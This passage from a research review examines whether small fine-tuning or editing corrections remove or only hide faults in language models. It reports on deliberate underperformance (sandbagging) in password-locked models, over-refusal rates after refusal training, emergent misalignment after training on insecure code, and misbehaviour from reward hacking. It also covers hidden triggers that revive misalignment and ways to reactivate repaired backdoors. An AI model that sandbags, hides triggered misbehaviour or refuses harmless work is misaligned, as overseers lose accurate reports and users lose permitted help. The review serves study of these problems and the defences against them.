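where ℓ is the greatest curvature of the loss and r, the effective rank, is roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves strongly. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, and the researchers take this to explain why the repair needed no more than ten epochs on versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

The theorem is about the loss on the training example. It would hold even if the model memorised the reply to the question about security checks and kept answering every other harmful request. So it doesn't show that the refusal spreads to other requests, which is the surprising part of the result.

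The theorem also explains the speed only loosely. If r were 20, the number of terms that sufficed in the editing experiment, and ℓ/μ were 1, its lowest possible value, the theorem would allow up to 92 updates to cut the remaining loss to a hundredth. The repair used ten. This is consistent with an upper limit, but some other property of the model must make the training so quick. The formula doesn't include the number of weights, but ℓ and μ could still change with the size of the model.

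### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

From one example of refusal, a model could learn to refuse only that question, all questions about security, all harmful requests, any request with an alarming word in it, or everything. The tests of harmful requests exclude the first two rules, and the tests of useful tasks exclude the last. Neither set of tests distinguishes a model that refuses harmful requests from one that refuses requests with alarming words.

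Researchers test for excessive refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill time. XSTest, a commonly used collection, has 250 of these and 200 unsafe requests for contrast. Zhang and colleagues do not report a test of this kind for their one-example repair. They test the repaired model on database queries, maths, summaries, general knowledge and conversation, where few requests sound dangerous. They mention excessive refusal only in the editing experiment, where it began just past the best setting.

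A sample answer in the paper adds to the doubt, because the repaired model seems to have learned a stock reply as well as when to use it. When asked for help with a bomb, the original Llama model explained that such devices are illegal and dangerous. The repaired model declined in one short sentence and told the user to follow safety guidelines, which is nearly how the training example ends.

Other studies have measured how refusal training affects harmless requests, though with more examples. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained to give a fixed refusal refused 9.2% of the safe requests in XSTest and 76.0% of the unsafe ones. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training on refusals stopped more than 90% of harmful answers from Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, but the models came to refuse more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. This over-refusal appeared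 early in training in a smaller Qwen model, so stopping after a few updates may not prevent it.

Adding ordinary harmless examples to the training data does not reliably help either. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) tested this with a general set of instructions, and in one run refusals of harmless requests still rose from 10% to 67%. Adding harmless requests that contained the same phrases as the harmful ones gave a much better balance. These harmless requests serve the same purpose as the photo of a bus with the logo in the lizard example.

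Repairing a model's safety training does not always cause excessive refusal. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) tests a related repair on the safe requests from XSTest and reports no problem with excessive refusal. It notes that the original models also refused most of the requests that the repaired models refused. However, the test searches answers for typical refusal phrases, so it can miss a polite refusal that is worded differently. For that reason, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* uses a language model to judge the answers.

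### Results from other groups

Both groups that retested the one-example repair were developing rival methods, so they had a reason to put less effort into making it work. Even so, their results differ from the original results by more than small changes in settings would normally explain.

In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples, most of them film reviews to classify as positive or negative. When a tenth of the examples were harmful, the single refusal reduced harmful answers on one test set and increased them on three others.

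| Test set | Harmful answers without repair | With one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 11.4% | 3.9% |
| DirectHarm4 | 15.8% | 22.5% |
| HarmBench | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| HEx-PHI | 11.0% | 15.5% |

*Safety at One Shot* tested the same model and also took its 330 requests from HEx-PHI, but its repaired model gave no harmful answers. The two groups judged answers with different classifiers, and Zhang, Yuan and colleagues trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Neither difference clearly explains why training on a refusal would make a model more harmful. On BeaverTails, the refusal example even raised the share of harmful answers from 1.6% to 3.4% when the fine-tuning data had contained nothing harmful, which suggests that the settings were a poor fit for the method.

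The repair still helped considerably where the damage was severe. After a model had been trained only on harmful examples, the repair cut its harmful answers on BeaverTails from 36.7% to 8.0%. For Mistral, it cut them from 49.4% to 15.1%. It had almost no effect on harmful requests written in Zulu, where the rate of harmful answers fell only from 66.8% to 65.2%. It also lowered accuracy on one of the useful tasks, sorting news articles by topic, from 83% to 76%.

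In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) changed all the weights during harmful fine-tuning and used three sets of harmful examples. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and also Qwen3.5 9B, which is newer than the models in the original study.

| Harmful training data | Llama, no repair | Llama, one refusal | Qwen, no repair | Qwen, one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, ShadowAlignment | 82% | 0% | 97% | 64% |
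| 500 examples, PureBad | 90% | 33% | 95% | 47% |
| 1,000 examples, SafeRLHF | 89% | 87% | 98% | 98% |

The figures are shares of unsafe answers. With 100 harmful examples, the result for Llama matches the original study exactly. With 1,000, the repair has almost no effect, although Zhang and colleagues reported complete success with the same number. The three sets of harmful examples differ in content as well as size, so the number of examples may not explain the different results.

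The amount of harmful training could explain why many of Qwen's answers were still unsafe after the repair. Ten small updates may be too few when earlier training has changed the weights a lot. Li and colleagues found some support for this when they trained Qwen on the 100 harmful examples for 30 epochs instead of five. After the repair, 77% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 64% when it had been trained for five epochs. If this explanation is right, more updates on the same refusal might help, but they would also increase the risk of excessive refusal.

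Both rival methods did much better in their developers' tests, but they use more data. *SLDR* trains two selected layers on 100 refusals and applies the correction only to requests that look harmful. With only 30 refusals, it reduced harmful answers on BeaverTails to 0.3%. *TRACE* prepares one correction per model in advance, using 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless examples, and at least 94% of answers were safe in every test. Li and colleagues leave finer distinctions between safe and harmful requests to future work, so some of that success could also come from refusing harmless requests.

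These results make it likely that one refusal example can repair light damage in some models. The claim that it works no matter how much harmful data the model was trained on is not true in general.

### Abilities that a model has learned to hide

A model can also lose an ability or only seem to have lost it. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) describes password-locked models, which researchers fine-tune to perform like a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. They are a test case for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Because the researchers know what a model can do with the password, they can measure how much of the ability a repair recovers.

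*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning on good answers without the password. On tasks that require a long text, a single good answer often restored most of the lost performance. Training on one easily recognisable type of problem also improved performance on other types.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the same recovery took a few hundred examples when the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. This is probably because a single letter is poor evidence of how the model should behave. With four options, a weak model can guess the right letter a quarter of the time, so the example fits both weak and strong performance. A long, correct solution is much better evidence because it contains many steps that a weak model would get wrong.

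When the demonstrations were often wrong, or the model could not imitate them well, performance stayed lower no matter how many demonstrations the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own good answers, could make up much of the shortfall if the poor demonstrations were a good enough starting point and someone could recognise a good answer.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* describes a method that needs no demonstrations. Adding random noise to models that had been prompted to do badly consistently improved their performance. Random noise contains no information about the task, so the models must already have had the ability.

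In one way, these experiments are better evidence for few-example repair than the work on refusals. A model can pass a test of harmful requests by refusing too much, but no equally simple behaviour will solve varied maths problems. If one worked solution restores performance across many such problems, the model must have kept the ability, and the example must have reactivated it.

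## Does a quick correction remove the fault or hide it?

A correction removes a fault if the repaired model then behaves like one that never had it, on any input and after any further training. It suppresses the fault if the weights still contain it and something can bring it back. A fault can be hidden in the same way as the ability of a password-locked model, which looks weak until a password or a good example brings that ability back.

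An ordinary test set cannot show whether a correction removed the fault or hid it, because the fault is absent from the answers in both cases. Researchers therefore give the repaired model inputs that resemble the bad training data, retrain it on a few bad examples to see how quickly the fault returns, or look for traces of the fault in its internal signals.

### Broad misbehaviour after training on insecure code

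Much of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security hole that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. A control model trained on secure answers to the same requests did none of this.

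Wang and colleagues trace the effect to characters, some of them malicious, that a model learns from its pretraining text. A malicious character would plausibly write insecure code, so training the model on insecure code makes it act more like that character in other ways too.

The fault depended partly on context from the start. When the prompts resembled coding tasks, the share of misaligned answers from GPT-4o rose from 20% to 65%.

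### Repair with about 140 good examples

If training has mainly strengthened a character already present in the model, a little good data might weaken it. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure answers and fine-tuned one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice. They then asked each copy 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, that tend to bring out bad behaviour.

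After 35 training steps, the copy trained on secure code gave 0.1% misaligned answers (a single ambiguous case), and the copy trained on health advice gave 0.5%. Each step used four examples, so 35 steps used 140, about 2% of the number of bad examples. Wang and colleagues give the number as 120 in their account of the experiment, 200 in a summary table and "a few hundred" in their abstract.

The health advice result is more surprising, since the advice didn't concern code or crime. But the copy trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the other copy. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from the original domain reverse the bad training more fully, while examples from another domain mainly suppress its spread. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became rarer, but some were still more common than in the original model after 180 steps, or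 720 examples. Wang and colleagues also warn that light fine-tuning may not work on other kinds of misalignment.

### Misalignment that returns with a coding prompt

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such a repair holds when the prompt resembles the bad data. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of good behaviour, which were ordinary user requests with answers from GPT-4.1. They then asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They asked each question both in plain form and with an instruction to fill in a template and give the answer as a Python string. The instruction did not mention bad behaviour.

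Training on more good examples reduced misaligned answers both with and without the coding instruction. After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the coding instruction, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate for the plain questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning misaligned behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains cues from the bad training data.

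The GPT-4o figure of 0.41% is small, about ten answers out of 2,400, compared with roughly one without the instruction. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions in each of three training runs. In the model they examined most closely, most of the misbehaviour occurred on two of the eight questions. The stronger evidence for a real effect is that the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 after as many as 43,000 good examples, and with a different source of good data. Other coding contexts also brought the behaviour back, including a note that the user is a professional Python programmer.

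All the good examples in this experiment were chat, so it tested repair with data from another domain, the case in which Wang and colleagues already suspected suppression. Secure code would have shown the model good behaviour in the same setting that triggers the bad behaviour. Neither group's main text reports how a model repaired with secure code answers the open questions under a coding prompt, so it is unknown whether that repair, which worked better for Wang and colleagues, would pass this test.

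Anthropic researchers found that much more of the fault remained in a more realistic setting. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on their tasks during reinforcement learning and had become more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in tests where the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself.

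### What a small share of bad data leaves behind

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code and good chat examples in one training set. A developer who has cleaned the data but missed some bad examples would be in a similar position.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, plain questions | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, plain questions | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
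| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The plain questions show almost no sign of the fault, even when 90% of the data is bad. With the coding prompt, a model trained on a mix with only 5% insecure code still gave some misaligned answers, though Dubiński and colleagues don't state the rate in their text.

Suppose a developer starts with 9,000 insecure examples and 1,000 good ones and wants to cut the insecure share to 20%. The developer would have to find and delete 97% of the insecure examples, leaving 250. Going by the table, this would lower GPT-4o's rate under the coding prompt from 25.0% to 22.3%. The estimate is rough, because deletion also shrinks the dataset, and a smaller number of bad examples may do less harm. Still, the answers to the plain questions would have looked fine both before and after the cleaning, so the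 developer could not tell from them whether it had worked.

Correcting the model afterwards worked far better than diluting the bad data. If the 6,000 insecure examples and 10,000 good ones in the repair experiment were mixed together, 37.5% of the data would be bad. Judging by the table, GPT-4o trained on such a mix would have a rate between 22% and 25% under the coding prompt. Training on the same kinds of data in sequence, with the good examples last, gave a rate of 0.41%. This favours late correction, at least with thousands of examples, though it may only mean that a model partly forgets what it learned first.

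A model can learn to misbehave mainly in certain contexts even when its good and bad training examples look alike. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. With 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned replies to the ordinary questions. It gave misaligned replies 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. But GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisoned recipes.

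This is much like a spurious correlation, with fish as the cue. A safe recipe for cod would count against the correlation, but more safe recipes for pork or pasta would not.

### Triggers that are hard to guess

A developer can test with prompts that resemble the bad data only if they know what that data looked like. Someone who did not know it contained insecure code would have little reason to ask for answers as Python strings.

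Some triggers are so odd that even someone who knew the training data would not guess them. Dubiński and colleagues found such triggers while testing inoculation prompting, a method that adds an instruction to the bad training examples to account for their behaviour. The idea is that a model told to act evil during training need not become evil in general. One dataset combined 90 questions whose answers fit Hitler's biography with 3,000 harmless examples. After training on it without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when the prompt used a formatting instruction from the 90 questions.

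The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the training largely or completely stopped the model from calling itself Hitler when the prompt lacked this instruction. When the prompt included it, those nine called themselves Hitler almost every time. Several also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters, though the rates varied greatly between models. The models apparently responded more to the words the prompt shared with the training data than to the prompt's meaning.

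Inoculation prevents a fault during training and does not correct one afterwards, so we can infer little from these rates about how well a repair would work. They do show that common sense is a poor guide to which prompts trigger a fault. A failure on any test prompt proves that the fault remains, but passing a finite list of prompts does not prove that it has gone.

### Forty examples and longer answers

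In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated training on risky and safe answers to see whether a model keeps traces of earlier rounds. They used Qwen2.5-14B and 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They trained one model on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again. Another model's training began and ended with safe answers. At regular points, they asked eight harmless questions and sampled 50 answers to each.

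The share of misaligned answers jumped soon after risky training began, then dropped within 40 safe examples, even faster than in GPT-4o. The model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky training.

In this last result, the repaired model was more resistant to the risky training than the original model, which had never had the fault but became misaligned after the same training. Removing the fault should only have restored the original behaviour, including this weakness.

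Rao and colleagues looked for another cause and found that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the repaired model became misaligned again in the next round of risky training. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

Their descriptions of this second run do not quite agree. In the abstract, they write that rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for length. In the results, they report that the model still realigned quickly when the lengths matched, but that bad training worked again. The results support only the narrower conclusion that the longer answers made the repair last. It is unclear how much the longer answers also sped it up.

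Rao and colleagues do not establish why length had this effect. A long answer contains more words to learn from, so 40 long examples are a bigger correction than 40 short ones. The model may also have learned to write at length, and that style may have protected it from a round of training on short, risky answers. Either way, the number of examples does not fully measure the size of a correction. The study used one model and mainly one dataset, so its findings may not hold for the repair of GPT-4o.

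### Retraining on a few bad examples

If a repaired model can become misaligned again, that is only weak evidence of a hidden fault, because a sound model can become misaligned too. A relearning test should therefore compare the repaired model with one that never had the fault. If the repaired model learns the bad behaviour much faster, it has probably kept part of the fault.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for image classifiers. They planted four kinds of backdoor, repaired the models with several leading methods, and then trained them for five passes on 1,000 photos. A few of these photos had the trigger and the attacker's label, but fewer than 1% as many as in the original poisoned training set. For CIFAR-10 with 5% of its photos poisoned, that means fewer than 25.

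All the leading repairs failed once the repaired models were trained on 1,000 photos. Attack success climbed back to about 82% on average after adversarial neuron pruning, which had looked very effective with 500 clean photos, and reached about 85% after FST, another leading method. A clean model trained on the same 1,000 photos hardly learned the backdoor, so the repaired models must have kept most of what makes it work.

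Min and colleagues included one repair for comparison that did last. They fine-tuned some models on photos that contained the real trigger and had the right labels, and attack success was low both before and after the retraining. They call this repair impractical because it requires full knowledge of the trigger. Another method reconstructs the trigger from the model and trains on photos with the reconstruction. That repair did not last, so an approximate trigger was apparently not enough.

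Their explanation is about distance. They compare the weights of the repaired model with those of the backdoored one by moving in a straight line between them:

weights at t = (1 − t) × repaired weights + t × backdoored weights

At t = 0 the model is the repaired one, and at t = 1 the backdoor is fully active. Most repairs stop close to the backdoored model on this line, where the attack barely fails, and a little retraining returns them to it. Training on the real trigger moves the model much further away. To get a similar effect, Min and colleagues designed a repair that calculates each update for a model partway along the line, then applies it to the repaired weights, which pushes them further from the backdoor. The method uses reconstructed triggers, and in their tests attack success remained low after retraining.

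An attacker usually can't retrain someone else's model, so Min and colleagues also trained a small network to add faint changes to photos that would make a repaired model respond as if the backdoor had returned. The changes altered each pixel by at most 6% of its range. The first version also fooled clean models, so it was exploiting a general weakness of image classifiers rather than a leftover backdoor. They then added a penalty for fooling the model repaired using the real trigger, and they report that the resulting changes reactivated the backdoor in repaired models.

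These experiments date from 2024, and newer repairs may do better. The comparison with a clean model still matters most for judging a correction, but Rao and colleagues did not include one in their second round of risky training. Their original model also became misaligned readily, so the fault's return after length matching does not show that the repair had left any of it in place.

### Signs of the fault inside the model

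A developer can also look for the fault without waiting for it to appear in the answers. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal signals into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs split GPT-4o's signals into 2.1 million features. They looked for features that became more active after bad training, then strengthened or weakened each one to see how the answers changed.

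The most important feature, which the researchers named the toxic persona, normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in models trained on bad data. Its activity separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from the aligned ones.

The feature also gave earlier warning than the questions did. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with varying shares of bad ones, misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was already clearly more active at 5% bad examples, while the score on the questions was still zero. This is consistent with the conditional fault that Dubiński and colleagues found at the same share, although nobody has shown that the feature causes it.

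In their main text, Wang and colleagues report only how the repaired models behaved, not how active the toxic persona feature was after the repair. If the feature had returned to its original level after 35 steps, that would be good evidence that the repair removed the fault. If it had stayed raised while the answers looked fine, the repaired model would resemble one trained on a dataset with 5% bad examples.

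Internal measurements do not always track behaviour. Earlier work had reported that the direction in which the weights move during training turns abruptly when a model becomes misaligned, so Rao and colleagues followed that direction. They saw one such turn, around step 200, but it did not coincide with the change in the answers, and later rounds showed many peaks with no clear relation to behaviour. An internal measurement is useful only if researchers have first shown that what it measures affects the fault, as Wang and colleagues did by strengthening and weakening their feature.

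### What the one-example studies tested

The two main studies of one-example correction mostly used the first of these tests. Zhang and colleagues ran their backdoor test on Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The table shows the share of the 330 harmful requests that each model complied with before and after the repair, which used one refusal without the trigger.

| Model | Original | Poisoned, with trigger | Repaired, with trigger | Repaired, without trigger |
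|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 92.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 82.4% | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 92.7% | 10.6% | 9.1% |

After the repair, the trigger still made a slight difference in Mistral (nine requests) and Qwen (five requests), which could be chance. This is the best evidence that correcting a model on examples without the trigger can also work on inputs that contain it. In contrast, the coding prompt still brought out misaligned answers after 10,000 good examples. This may be because all 330 requests were openly harmful, so the model could recognise them with or without the trigger, whereas a question about making a quick buck contains nothing to refuse. A model that refuses too readily would also produce a table like this one.

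In their main text, Zhang and colleagues do not report retraining the repaired model on harmful examples. Their internal analysis examines the gradient of the refusal and does not look for traces of the harmful training.

Yang and colleagues measured attack success on photos with the logo, so a fault that appears only with the logo would show up in their results. They also published maps of the image regions the model relied on, which show it relying on the lizard again after the edit. These maps describe how the model reaches its current answer, but they don't show whether the association between the logo and "tench" remains in the weights. The main text doesn't include a retraining test.

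A quick correction could plausibly remove the fault or only hide it. The edit uses the real trigger with the right response, much like the only comparison repair that held in the experiments by Min and colleagues. But its formula also minimizes the disturbance to the edited layer, and the other layers stay the same unless the procedure selects them too. Layers before the edit can still detect the logo, and layers after it can still turn the old signal into "tench". Reversing one rank-one change might be enough to restore the backdoor.

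Min and colleagues' test would settle this for the lizard classifier with only 1,000 photos and five passes. The comparison is harder because it requires a model of the same kind that never had the backdoor. A research group can train one, but a developer who chose a one-example repair because retraining was too expensive usually can't.

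## Does correcting one fact also correct what follows from it?

Correcting a single fact in a language model usually doesn't correct the facts that follow from it. For example, a model trained on text from 2021 names Boris Johnson as the British Prime Minister, but by April 2023 the right answer was Rishi Sunak. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that correcting this should also change the model's answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?"

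The lizard classifier had a correct response to restore, but the old language model's training text didn't include the fact that Sunak was Prime Minister, so the correction has to supply that answer.

Correcting the Prime Minister's name may not correct the model's answer about the Prime Minister's wife. Newspapers often mentioned Carrie Johnson as the Prime Minister's wife, so the model may have stored that as a separate fact, which the correction doesn't change. Otherwise the model has to work out the answer in two steps, by identifying the Prime Minister and then that person's wife, and the second step has to use the corrected answer from the first.

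### Writing a new fact into a layer

ROME, the method Meng and colleagues introduced for language models, uses the same rank-one formula as the image edits. It needs a key that stands for the subject and a value that stands for the new fact.

The key is the signal inside the chosen layer at the last token of the subject's name, here the end of "United Kingdom". This signal varies with the words before the name, so the researchers average it over 50 short random texts that end with the name.

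In the image edits, the value came from a clean photo, but ROME has to use gradient descent to find a layer output that makes the model complete "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is" with "Rishi Sunak". The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "United Kingdom is a", so that the model still treats the United Kingdom as a country. ROME then writes the key and value into one layer. Its successor, MEMIT, can insert many facts at once. When MEMIT edits a single fact, it differs from ROME only in spreading the change over several layers, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023).

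Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, such as the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table gives results for GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. MEND trains a second network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a suitable weight change.

| Method | New answer preferred, edited statement | New answer preferred, paraphrases | Old answer preferred, similar subjects |
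|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| MEND | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three measures. However, the test was lenient because the new answer only had to be more likely than the old one, so a model could pass even if it would have given a third answer.

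The edits also work in only one direction. A model that now completes "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is" correctly may still answer incorrectly when asked which office Rishi Sunak holds, and correcting that takes a second edit.

### Questions that depend on the edited fact

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) designed six tests of what an edit should and should not change. They counted only edits that worked, and only questions for which the model already knew the other facts needed to answer. The table illustrates four of the tests with the Prime Minister example and gives ROME's average accuracy on GPT-2 across all the edits in the study.

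| What the test covers | Example | Correct after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical implications | Which office does Rishi Sunak hold? | 26.5% |
| Facts about the new answer | Who is married to the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom? | 37.9% |
| Indirect descriptions of the subject | Who is Prime Minister of the country whose capital is London? | 37.7% |
| Other facts about the subject | What is the capital of the United Kingdom? | 37.6% |

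The last row is perhaps the most worrying. London is still the capital, and the model could answer this kind of question before the edit, but it got most of them wrong afterward. The test by Meng and colleagues didn't detect this damage because it covered similar subjects instead of other facts about the same subject.

Edits carried over much better to other names for the subject, such as "UK", with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. The sixth test covers relations that can have several answers. For example, adding a new brother should not erase an existing sister.

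Well-known subjects were harder to edit consistently. After GPT-J was edited with ROME, its accuracy on the logical implications of the edits was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for well-known ones, probably because more facts depend on well-known subjects. A head of government is likely to be in the well-known group.

In a sample of GPT-2's errors after ROME edits, 42% were wrong names or unrelated text, 31% were evasions such as "unknown", and only 27% were the old answer. In most of these errors, the edit had disrupted what followed from the old fact without putting the right consequences in its place.

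Cohen and colleagues got the best results in this study by putting the new fact in the prompt, introduced by "Imagine that", and then asking their question, without changing any weights. With LLaMA, a model with seven billion weights, this method beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average.

Zhong and colleagues tested longer chains of facts. One of their datasets uses real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, including the change of UK prime minister from Johnson to Sunak. They kept only chains whose unedited facts GPT-J could recall, and counted an answer as correct if the model correctly answered any of three wordings of the question.

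| GPT-J | Recalls the edited fact | Recalls every fact in the chain | Answers the combined question | Answers it when writing out the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing, old answers | | 100.0% | 34.3% | 46.8% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 19.5% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| MEND | 99.0% | 98.5% | 16.0% | 38.2% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 97.7% | 0.3% | 11.3% |
| MEMIT | 100.0% | 98.9% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

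After a ROME edit, the model could nearly always name the new Prime Minister and, when asked separately, his wife. But it almost never combined the two facts to answer who the Prime Minister's wife was.

The order of the layers may explain this. Meng and colleagues argue that middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model reads its name, and higher layers then copy the result to the end of the prompt. If so, "Sunak" emerges after the middle layers, too late for them to retrieve his wife's name. Writing out the steps may help because the model then reads "Sunak" as text and processes it from the first layer. The unedited model may have done better because its training text often stated the combined facts directly.

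Zhong and colleagues propose storing corrections in a list outside the model. Their method, MeLLo, has the model split a question into steps, answer each one, and check the answer against the most relevant entry in the list. GPT-J answered 85.9% of the combined questions this way when the list contained the facts for one question, but only 30.7% when it contained those for all 1,868. The accuracy of GPT-3.5, a stronger model, fell only from 91.1% to 85.5%. A developer who controls the whole system can use such a list, but the model itself still has the old facts.

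Researchers are still studying this problem. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests ROME separately on questions that use the edited fact in the first step and questions that use it in the second. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) also deals with the consequences of edits.

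### Finding the layer to edit

Editing a fact where the model stores it seems reasonable. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to look for that place. They added noise to the subject's name until the model lost the right answer, then restored the original signals in a few layers at a time. If the answer returned, those layers carried information about the fact. On average, restoring the middle layers had the strongest effect, and editing with ROME also worked best there.

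Hase and colleagues checked whether this holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits were slightly less successful when tracing had found more of the fact there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

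The 94.7% figure is less impressive than it sounds because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from failures at that one layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But the finding also held for paraphrases and similar subjects, and tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact.

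Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. A developer can then change the answer without finding where the model stores the old fact, and the old fact may still be there.

Measurements have been more useful for choosing which layer to edit in image classifiers. Yang and colleagues' score picked the best layer in 50% to 80% of models, depending on the type of network. This is consistent with the result for facts, because causal tracing shows where information passes through the network, while the image score estimates the effect of an edit.

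### Realistic tests and repeated edits

Even the high scores on the edited fact itself depend on how researchers test it. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that the usual tests help the model.

Suppose the correct answer is "Rishi Sunak". The usual test gives the model "Rishi" and then checks whether it continues with "Sunak", even if the model would have started with "Boris". The test also stops at the length of the correct answer, so a model that would have generated "Rishi Sunak Boris Johnson" passes.

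The researchers removed these aids one at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3 8B. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Test | ROME | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| The prompt includes task instructions | 93.0% | 93.7% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 80.0% |
| Another model judges whether the answer is correct | 78.3% | 75.1% |
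| The answer ends where the model stops | 55.6% | 52.8% |

In the full test on questions the models had originally got wrong, ROME corrected 61% on average across three models, MEMIT 59% and fine-tuning 58%. The newer editors WISE and GRACE, which store corrections in added components, corrected 12% and 2%. Models edited with them often gave the right answer and then added something false. Plain fine-tuning had compared poorly with ROME in the early tests, but here it was nearly as good at making a single correction.

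None of these methods handled 1,000 corrections made one after another well. ROME's success rate fell to 0.1% in all three models, and MEMIT's was no higher than 0.2%. Fine-tuning kept between 23% and 53% of the corrections but severely damaged other answers. In Llama 3, only 0.4% of answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. Yang, Sun and colleagues write that the methods other than fine-tuning had an average success rate of 9.3%, but that figure includes fine-tuning. Without it, the average in their table is about 3%.

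Later edits seem to overwrite earlier ones. When MEMIT made 100 edits in five batches, success on the first batch dropped sharply as the others were added. The rank-one formula protects typical text but gives no special protection to newly inserted facts, and small disturbances add up. MEMIT did best when it calculated all the edits together, though no method exceeded 30% for 1,000 edits in the batch tests on Llama 3.

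This matters less for a developer who wants to remove one backdoor, but keeping a model up to date with the news would take thousands of edits.

### Training on thousands of documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to change a fact together with its consequences by training on many different texts. They used 24 false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

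The documents for one fact contained about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate, not counting the fine-tuning. That is far more data than a single edit needs, but very little compared with the amount needed to train a model from scratch.

They compared this with prompting and with AlphaEdit, a recent editor that, like ROME, changes the value stored under a key. The models had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate its maintenance budget. The trained and prompted models generally used the false temperature in these tasks, but the edited models did not do so reliably. AlphaEdit often changed one aspect of a fact without changing the rest. Giving it many more versions of each statement did not consistently help, so the number of versions alone does not explain the difference.

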